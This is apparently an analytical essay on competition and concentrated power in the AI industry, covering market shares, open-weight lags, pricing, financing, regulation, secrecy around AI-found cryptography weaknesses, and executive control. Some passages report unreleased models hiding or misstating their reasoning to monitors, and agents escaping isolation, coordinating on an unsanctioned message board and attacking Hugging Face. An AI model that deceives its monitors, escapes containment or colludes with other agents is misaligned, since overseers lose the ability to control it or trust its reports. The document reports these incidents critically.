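The best public record of changes in use is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which combines data from the routing service OpenRouter with records of what companies bought through Microsoft's Azure cloud. On OpenRouter, a leading model typically stayed in first place for only a few months. The ten most-used models of December 2025 had 20 per cent of the market four months earlier and did not exist ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025.

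Three of the four economists have posts at Microsoft or Amazon, and both companies benefit if the market looks competitive. A bigger problem is that OpenRouter misses much of the market. OpenAI is absent from that list of leaders, although Korinek and Vipra put it well ahead in users and revenue at the end of 2024.

The ranking by capability has changed just as fast. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests), the lead passed between OpenAI and Google four times in under four months. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November with 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 retook it in December with 153.7. Google led again in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 156.6, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later, at 157.7.

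The contest was less dramatic than that suggests, because the margin of error on each score is several points, much larger than any of these leads except the first. It is more accurate to say that OpenAI and Google were level, with Anthropic a point or two behind and Meta about three points behind by April.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from June 2026, also takes price into account. It draws a frontier of the most capable models available at each price. The number of developers on that frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and models usually stay on it for only a few months.

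Many developers have entered the market, but mostly at the lower-priced end. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 developers in their data at the start of 2025 and 85 at the end. Most of the newcomers released open-weight models, while the number of developers with closed models, who earn nearly all the revenue, hardly changed.

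The biggest exception is xAI, which Musk founded in March 2023 and which released a model ranked among the top three 17 months later. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the frontier is contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", though very few people could spend that much. Musk's entry made the market less of an oligopoly, but it hardly addresses critics' worries about what a few very rich men can do.

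Customers also switch developers less than changes in the lead suggest. Fradkin and his co-authors find that demand for a new model seldom comes from rival developers' users, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*. Most of the demand for a new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series, for instance, comes from people who were using the previous Sonnet.

The share of customer firms using more than one model rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still relied on one model for over 90 per cent of their usage, and Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation. Even so, a firm that has tested a second supplier can switch more quickly if the first raises its prices.

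### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge, because customers can run them on any cloud or on their own machines. The further open-weight models lag behind the best models, the weaker this limit is. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in Epoch AI's previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

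The test is generous to open models. Epoch re-estimated its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of those runs. When the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old. The average gap of 8 points is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

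Open models lag further behind closed ones on harder tests. *How far behind are open models* put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers of open models probably tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in skills useful for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months for the same skills in October 2026, and about seven months for visual reasoning in September. All of these figures leave out closed developers' most capable unreleased models.

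The lag may also move in cycles. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, one leading developer found something new and jumped ahead, then the others worked out how it was done and closed the gap. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, however, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

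Both accounts could be right. Each model loses its lead within a year, so its developer can't charge a high price for it for long. But a developer that keeps paying to develop new models, and always has the next one ready, can stay half a year ahead indefinitely.

Competition from open models also depends on companies choosing to give them away. Meta released its Llama models when it was behind, and doing so lost it few sales because it earns its money from advertising. It has since moved towards closed releases, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success.

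### Falling prices

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving every year. Demirer and colleagues report a fall of about a thousandfold on a different measure, the price of a level of capability that was the best available in 2023. The average price customers paid per token, the unit of text by which developers charge, stayed about the same because people kept moving to better models. The OECD warns that total bills may even be rising because AI agents use far more tokens for each task than chatbots do.

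Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they look, because a monopolist's prices can also fall when its costs do, and better chips and methods have greatly cut the cost of running a model. Profit margins would be better evidence. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until nobody makes money on an extra sale.

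By the end of 2025 buyers no longer saw the products as nearly identical. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same benchmark results, yet their share of tokens in Demirer and colleagues' data never reached 30 per cent. Customers of closed models were paying about ten times as much, perhaps for reliability or support that benchmarks don't measure, or out of habit.

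### What could make a lead permanent

Korinek and Vipra base their warning on the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Those markets also began with a first mover, a rush of entrants and years of losses. Most of the entrants then ran out of money, and the few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra ask which of the forces behind that outcome exist in AI.

Fixed costs are the clearest reason a lead might last. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and each extra answer costs little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on frontier training runs had been growing about threefold a year.

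Costs that rise this fast reduce the number of developers a market can support. Suppose that developers together earn $10 billion a year after paying to run their models, and that each must spend $1 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support ten of them. If earnings double and that cost triples, it can support only six. Korinek and Vipra see a growing tendency towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. But better models also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra do not know whether the market or the costs will grow faster.

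The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's newsletter describes three ways a developer might close such a gap. Inventing better methods probably favours the richer developer, because most of a developer's compute goes on experiments. Copying published or leaked methods helps both sides. Training on the output of a rival's model, often called distillation, helps developers who are behind much more than it helps the leaders, and might let them match a model with several times less compute. The newsletter's guess, based on evidence that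 is patchy by its own account, is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap but does not close it.

Data from users matters less than it did for search engines or social networks. Unlike a social network, ChatGPT becomes little more useful to people when others join. Conversations supply training material, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider it the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind, if a model learns much less from each extra batch than from the one before. Inertia may matter more, since people tend to stay with the chatbot they are used to.

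Google is an obvious test of whether control of distribution decides which AI company leads. It can put its Gemini models into Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail, and it has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. Yet Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* cites an informal survey on coding tools in which fewer than 1 per cent of respondents preferred Gemini. Distribution could matter much more among consumers, because they can use the assistant already installed on their phones without comparing it with others, while programmers compare tools as part of their work.

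### AI that speeds up AI research

The last force, which the platforms of the 2000s lacked, is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. If a developer's best internal model makes its researchers faster, the developer will finish the next model sooner, and that model will make them faster still. The leader pulls further ahead with each round unless the difficulty of making progress grows faster than the tools improve. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and its owner ends up with a monopoly that nobody can challenge.

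In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect grading its own contribution. Anthropic is also about to sell shares, so it has reason to favour a high figure.

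If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would run 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the results, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. So even taken at face value, the 26 per cent share does not mean a 26 per cent lead. The share rose from below 1 per cent in six months, which is more striking than its current level.

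For a lead to become permanent this way, the loop would also have to run faster at one developer than at the others. At present several developers have strong models, and anyone can pay to use the models Anthropic sells. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. It also noted that leading developers could keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to chosen customers. In that case the turnover of 2025 and 2026 would be a poor guide to the future, because it happened while rivals could still use and learn from one another's best products.

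### The case that no lead in models can last

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues instead that the business of selling foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, has no lasting defence. Bigger training runs bring smaller and smaller improvements, he writes. He cites a broad test of knowledge on which the score rose only from roughly 70 to 86.4 per cent between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while the cost of training rose more than tenfold. Most of the training text and many of the methods are public. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a reported cost of under $6 million, and OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

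If he is right, models are becoming a commodity whose price will fall to the cost of running them, and the profits will go to cloud providers and companies with specialised data. A customer can switch models in an afternoon, but moving years of data and software to another cloud is slow and expensive.

Parts of Grogan's argument do not hold up. The score of 70 per cent belongs to GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, according to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent, so the tenfold rise in cost brought a gain of about 42 points, not 16. Grogan also finds R1 a thousand times cheaper than the frontier models of 2025 and 2026, which were forecast to cost $5–10 billion. But R1 matched o1, an earlier model, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about a tenth of the computation o1 did, though it calls its figure for o1 a guess. Grogan claims that open models had reached the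 frontier by early 2026, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four months or more in the same period.

His own revenue figures also seem to count against his argument. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $3 billion in May 2025 to about $9 billion at the end of the year, well after DeepSeek had supposedly shown that the product was a commodity.

The point about cloud computing is much stronger, but it doesn't refute the market claim. It implies that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold the lasting power, rather than Altman and Amodei.

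### Leads that depend on borrowed money

Grogan also describes how money circulates in the industry. A cloud company invests in a developer, the developer spends the money on that company's computing, and the cloud company books the spending as revenue while its stake gains value. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024 and valued its stake at $60.6 billion by February 2026. It calculated that value with internal models because the stake had no market price.

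The Bank of England gave a similar warning in its Financial Stability Report of late November 2026, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank was worried about financial stability, because stress in one part of such a system spreads easily to others. The warning also matters for the market claim, because it means that some of today's leads depend on lenders who could decide to stop lending.

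A crash could, however, leave AI more concentrated than before by driving out weaker developers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have income from other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly needed outside money. The OECD expects firms that own their infrastructure to cope better with tighter credit and higher energy prices than smaller rivals. The platforms Korinek and Vipra discuss became dominant after a similar shake-out.

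### Buying, tying and blocking

Competition is meant to reward firms that win customers with a better or cheaper model. Exclusion is different because it makes a rival with a good product fail for lack of chips, data or a way to reach customers. American law similarly allows a firm to have a monopoly but not to win or keep one by shutting rivals out.

Critics complain most about deals in which a large firm hires a start-up's staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own chatbot, and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy". The buyer gets the benefits of a takeover without formally buying the company, which makes it harder for competition authorities to review the deal.

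All three deals removed an independent competitor. But Korinek and Vipra think the rapidly rising cost of training played a significant part in them, and a start-up that can't afford to train its next model may welcome such a deal. The more troubling case came in December 2025, when Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder for a reported $20 billion. Groq's chips for running AI models competed with Nvidia's, in the market where Nvidia is already closest to a monopoly.

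Exclusive deals have proved less durable than they seemed, as AI developers grew important enough to bargain. Microsoft's investment made it OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra feared in 2024 that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI while building its own models. Microsoft relaxed the arrangement in January 2025, and that November OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic's models, which were already available through Amazon's and Google's clouds, are now on Microsoft's too.

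The same thing happened to a restriction that OpenAI imposed. In its October 2024 funding round, it insisted that investors, including Nvidia, agree not to back its rivals. A year later, Nvidia and Microsoft both announced investments in Anthropic. Google also owns part of Anthropic while competing with it, and Microsoft has now invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other and with its own models. The problem with such cross-holdings is that a company with a stake in a rival gains less from undercutting it, although it also gains less from driving it out of business.

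Limits on learning from a competitor's model are the hardest to judge. The leading developers' terms forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens that way. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has complained that someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it reasons.

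The developers can fairly say that nobody would pay for expensive research if rivals could copy the result for a fraction of the cost. Yet they trained their own models on other people's writing, and OpenAI told the British government that training without copyrighted material would be "impossible". Distillation is smaller developers' best way to keep up, so a ban that worked would lengthen every lag described above, though developers have so far had trouble enforcing one.

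Access to data raises a similar issue. Google trains on material from YouTube, Meta on Facebook and Instagram, and xAI on posts from X. Companies with a lot of data have also restricted the automated programs that other developers use to collect it. Korinek and Vipra include this among their concerns about competition. These restrictions look more like exclusion than most of the licensing deals do, because rivals can't easily buy a substitute for the data.

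### What courts and regulators have decided

Regulators have investigated the partnerships between cloud companies and developers but have mostly not intervened. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in January 2024 into Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that the deals could make it harder for others to get compute and for the developers to change providers. They also found that the deals required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, which supports Grogan's description of the loop. The report led to no order against the companies. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that it could not treat Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger because Microsoft had not gained lasting control, and Britain's competition authority reached a similar decision in March 2025.

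The US Department of Justice also investigated chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers get more out of their processors. The European Commission approved the deal without conditions in December 2024, and Nvidia completed it the same month.

The clearest finding that a company shut out rivals concerns Google's search engine. In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered it to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts for distributing its products. He included the Gemini app in the ban so that Google could not repeat in AI what it had done in search. Google can still pay to have its products placed on phones. It appealed in January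 2026.

The FTC sued Meta to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which the agency described as buying up threats. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. He found that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, because people now spent so much of their time on TikTok and YouTube. He based the decision on the rivals that had emerged since the purchases, whatever Meta had intended when it made them. The FTC appealed.

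In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into new Meta terms that would keep rival general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp while Meta's own assistant stayed. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that Meta was breaking competition law, and said it intended to order a temporary halt to the terms. If the Commission is right, this is a plain example of exclusion, because the rival chatbots would lose access to users whether or not those users preferred them.

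Large firms have eliminated rivals in the commercial sense, by absorbing start-ups and paying to keep competitors' products away from users. In Google's case, a court found this illegal. But the rivals they absorbed left with jobs, licence fees or a good price for their shares, a much milder outcome than "eliminating" suggests in the intent claim. The largest developers have not eliminated one another either. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were all still releasing competitive models in 2025 and 2026, often with money or computing power from a company that would have gained from their failure.

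## What the leading labs know and decide that outsiders cannot see

Market shares measure only what companies sell, not what they keep private. At the start of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was among the best models anyone could buy, but OpenAI had finished training the much stronger GPT-4 the previous August. For about half a year, until GPT-4's release in March, only OpenAI and the outsiders it told knew how capable AI had become.

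The argument's fourth premise concerns knowledge that only the labs have. A developer may have models that only its staff can use and training methods it has never published. It may discover something dangerous in testing, such as a way to break a widely used encryption method. It also knows how it trained its models to handle moral and political questions, while users can only infer this from the models' answers.

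Developers also hold records of what people ask their chatbots, and outsiders know little about these records beyond what the companies release. OpenAI's September 2025 study of ChatGPT use drew on 1.5 million conversations, which the company has not made public. Privacy is a good reason to withhold them, but withholding them lets OpenAI decide which questions anyone can use them to study.

### Models that stay inside the company

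Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these models safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to control, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

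Outsiders already had some clues. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. In July, unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Executives had warned in general terms that AI was advancing too fast to keep safe. But even after the article, only people inside the companies knew which models had failed which tests.

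Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates. Readers can't tell how many employees "many" means, and people who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, neither company disputed the account in its reply. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

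The safety argument for keeping such a model internal is that a company that can't control a model should not offer it to millions of people, some of whom will try to misuse it. The company also loses sales by withholding the model, so this kind of secrecy is not an obvious way to get rich. But as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can escape its test environment before any customer has used it.

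The argument for accountability is that a company still benefits from a model it withholds, for instance by using it to speed up its own research. Some people think the solution is to keep the most capable models inside the leading companies and give outsiders access through products for science, mathematics and business. The companies would then decide who can use the best AI and for what.

The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety and release the models, whereas critics of concentrated power fear that the companies will keep them to themselves. Releasing a dangerous model would satisfy the critics but do what the employees feared. A company could partly address both concerns by letting independent experts test the model and publish their findings, without allowing outsiders to use it for anything else.

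Internal models also make the leaders' advantage hard to measure. Epoch AI measured a four-month lag for open-weight models, but it compared them only with public ones. If a developer uses a model internally for five months before releasing it, open models are about nine months behind the best model in existence. If the developer never releases it, outsiders cannot calculate the gap.

### The cryptography findings

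Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that experts believe would take too long to solve for an attack to be practical. A faster way to solve one of these problems would weaken every system that uses it. Governments and companies are already replacing current encryption with post-quantum encryption, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

Two discoveries became public within a week, and Anthropic handled them very differently. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers one of them, a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Anthropic published the work on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of 21 named cryptographers, reviewed it and found no practical threat, because the attack would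 need more computation than attacks already known.

The other discovery affects codes in use today. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in these codes "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods, the names of the affected codes or the exact dates of discovery.

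Others learned of the discovery in stages. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had also been briefed. The public found out on 2 December, when American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current codes, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The National Security Agency (NSA) still urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum codes immediately.

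Even leading experts could only guess what had prompted the warning. Two days earlier, Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, had discussed the rumours but admitted he had no inside knowledge. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected reactions to the warning. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of codes, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common code. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of detail increased fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

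Some of the alarm came before the warning. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that the labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells".

There is a strong case for withholding the method, because criminals and hostile states could use it if the companies published it before people had replaced the affected codes. In computer security, it is normal to tell a body that can organise repairs before telling everyone else. The companies also defend looking for weaknesses, since people come to trust codes that survive attempts to break them. Knodel, writing before the joint statement, thinks the institutions for handling such discoveries already exist and are improving, and that the public should sometimes wait to be told.

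Komaitis (2026), in *Who Governs the People Who Can Break the Internet?*, thinks those institutions are largely absent. He objects that the public must trust the companies that develop these capabilities to decide when to reveal the risks and who may examine them. He warns that if just one company kept such a discovery to itself, the rest of the world would be in a very precarious position. He considers the response to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance a better model. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, debated the problem openly and exchanged more than a thousand emails over the final review of one document.

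That process worked because Snowden had already made the facts public. Engineers on an open mailing list can't debate an attack that nobody is allowed to describe. But they could agree in advance on who should hear about such a discovery and how soon.

Komaitis's worst case did not happen, because both companies reported their discoveries. Yet the public knows much less about how serious the secret discovery is than about the published one. Named experts from universities and companies assessed the published attack, and other cryptographers could check their verdict, but people have to rely on the companies and government agencies to judge the secret one. The NSA, which heard about it first, also spies on foreign communications and could exploit a weakness that others had not repaired. Its public warning is some evidence that it put defence first. A group like CIRG could examine the secret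 work in confidence and publish its judgement of the danger without revealing the method.

The missing information makes it harder for outsiders to plan their own security. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum codes in the first half of 2027, while Britain has kept its deadline of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Both timetables come from organisations that know more about the discovery than a hospital or a bank does, so the hospital can't tell which to follow. The choice matters now because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

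The case is also weaker evidence of unchecked corporate power than it first appears, because the companies did not decide alone. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's private pressure on AI companies to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA told the companies to halt AI research on encryption, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). It was also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (The Jerusalem Post). Government involvement limits what executives can do, but when it is also secret, voters can't judge the companies or the government.

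### How much frontier research is still published

Developers publish less about their best models than they once did. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though tougher criteria may explain some of the fall. In 2025 IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, which suggests that secrecy is partly a choice, although IBM has fewer secrets about frontier models to protect.

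Counting papers would not reveal this change, because a company can publish hundreds a year and still hold back the few that would help a rival.

Companies also employ many of the people who could check their work. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. These figures are old, and the hiring figures cover all of industry rather than just the few frontier developers, but they help explain why few academics can reproduce a frontier result.

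Methods still spread quickly. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek matched it with R1 four months later and published its method. Employees also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and California, where many of the developers are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, so a third developer might well find them too, even without a leak.

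A lab's advantage in methods seems to last months more often than years. But test results do not spread the same way, because a rival can work out how to build a similar model without learning how the original behaved when its developer tried to control it.

### Who chooses a model's values

Leo XIV objected to a morality for AI "determined by a few", and the technical means to impose one exist. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe can also be used for censorship and manipulation. A developer can filter the text a model learns from. This is expensive but has the most thorough effect, because a model generally can't describe an event that is missing from all its training text. A developer can also train an existing model to prefer some answers and refuse others. The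 cheapest method is to add hidden instructions to every conversation, and the developer can easily change them.

China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is clear evidence of political control over models, but by the state rather than by executives.

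Musk is the better example for critics of the executives. He publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Grok's tone soon changed. In May 2025 Grok also began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ball and Hackemann treat this as a deliberate effort to promote Musk's politics, while xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions. Either way, someone at xAI changed what a widely used chatbot told people about politics.

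Users noticed the change within hours because it was crude. They would be much less likely to notice if a developer carefully removed one side of a dispute from the training text. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often developers slant their models.

Defenders reply that companies publish their rules and that users can switch. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec and Anthropic's are in a constitution for Claude. xAI began publishing Grok's hidden instructions after the South Africa episode. Critics can use these documents to compare a model's answers with its developer's published rules, but they can't inspect the training itself. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 also covers only its general-access models, so outsiders learn little from it about the values of a model kept for special or internal use.

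Customers' ability to switch models is a check on developers whose bias is obvious, but it does little for people who don't notice the bias or whose employer or phone maker chose the model for them. Different models can also share a bias that no developer intended. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when prompted in simplified Chinese, because Chinese censorship had shaped the available training text.

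### What the existing checks miss

Outside evaluators can reveal a lot when a company gives them access. After the Hugging Face break-in, the independent evaluator METR examined the behaviour of the OpenAI agents responsible. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Few companies would volunteer such findings about themselves. But METR can't force a developer to show it a model, and evaluators can't investigate incidents or discoveries they don't know about.

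Government institutes can handle secrets that a company could not safely give to an academic. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, but it concentrates on security, so its tests are of little use for judging whether a chatbot favours its owner's politics. The public also depends on what officials are willing to release. When journalists asked the National Cyber Security Centre why the details of the cryptographic discovery were secret, its chief technology officer said that was a question "for NSA".

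California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that cover unreleased models. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers write those assessments themselves, and the public has no right to see the summaries. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A weakness that a model finds in someone else's encryption probably does not count as an incident. The European Union's AI Act largely leaves out models that companies use only internally.

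The Californian law also protects whistleblowers, but chiefly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to the press, where Mills's sources went. Employees can report only what they know, and Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their cryptography findings. The restriction makes the method harder to steal, but it also means that fewer employees could report it if a company misused the method.

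## How much power individual executives have over their firms

The argument's third premise is that a few individuals, rather than boards or ordinary shareholders, decide what the leading firms do. This matters because an executive who knows something outsiders don't can use it only if nobody inside the company can overrule him. In a typical American company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can dismiss him. The surest way for a chief executive to keep his job is therefore to hold most of the votes that elect the board.

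### How a minority of shares becomes a majority of votes

Dual-class shares let a founder hold most of the votes without owning most of the shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder owns 13, with ten votes each, and other people own 87, with one vote each. The founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg has about 13 per cent of Meta's shares and 61 per cent of its votes.

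A shareholder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all others carry one, needs more than one-eleventh of the shares (about 9.1 per cent) for a majority of the votes. The founder in the example could sell three shares, which would normally drop to one vote each, and still win every vote by 100 to 90. But if he sold none and the company issued 50 new one-vote shares, his 130 votes would be only 49 per cent of the total. Google has avoided this problem since 2014 by issuing shares with no votes.

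According to Cohen, lawyers first used the structure to help closely held firms, such as publishers, raise money from the public. In the 1980s companies adopted it as a defence against hostile takeovers, and around 2000 technology start-ups began using it to keep their founders in charge. She argues that the structure ended an old bargain, under which companies that wanted to grow with the public's money had to accept more accountability. Ordinary shareholders know they are powerless but are content with their profits. Venture investors could insist on different rules for new start-ups, but they often benefit from the current ones.

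Figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter fit this account. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Investors who earn such returns have little reason to object to the structure. The structure may not have caused the returns, though, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes.

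Cohen also counts Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that reserved control for their founders, because the founders held very large stakes when the companies went public. But founders with ordinary shares lose voting power as they sell them. Bill Gates now owns about 1 per cent of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos less than a tenth of Amazon, so her account fits these two companies less well today than it did when they went public.

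### Who can remove whom

The table shows who controls seven leading AI companies. The holdings for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia come from their 2025 proxy statements, which go to shareholders before annual votes. OpenAI's date from its restructuring in October 2025, and Anthropic's come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

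| Company | Main voting power | Who chooses the board | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace it |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 52% together | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk, through SpaceX's two tiers of shares | Musk | In practice, only Musk |
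| Anthropic | Seven founders jointly, 50.1% | A trust chooses most directors, the founders the rest | The board, most of whose members the trust can replace |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, which owned about 26% and has special voting rights | The foundation | The board, whose members the foundation can replace |
| Microsoft | Spread among many shareholders | All shareholders | The board |
| Nvidia | Spread among many shareholders; Jensen Huang has under 4% | All shareholders | The board |

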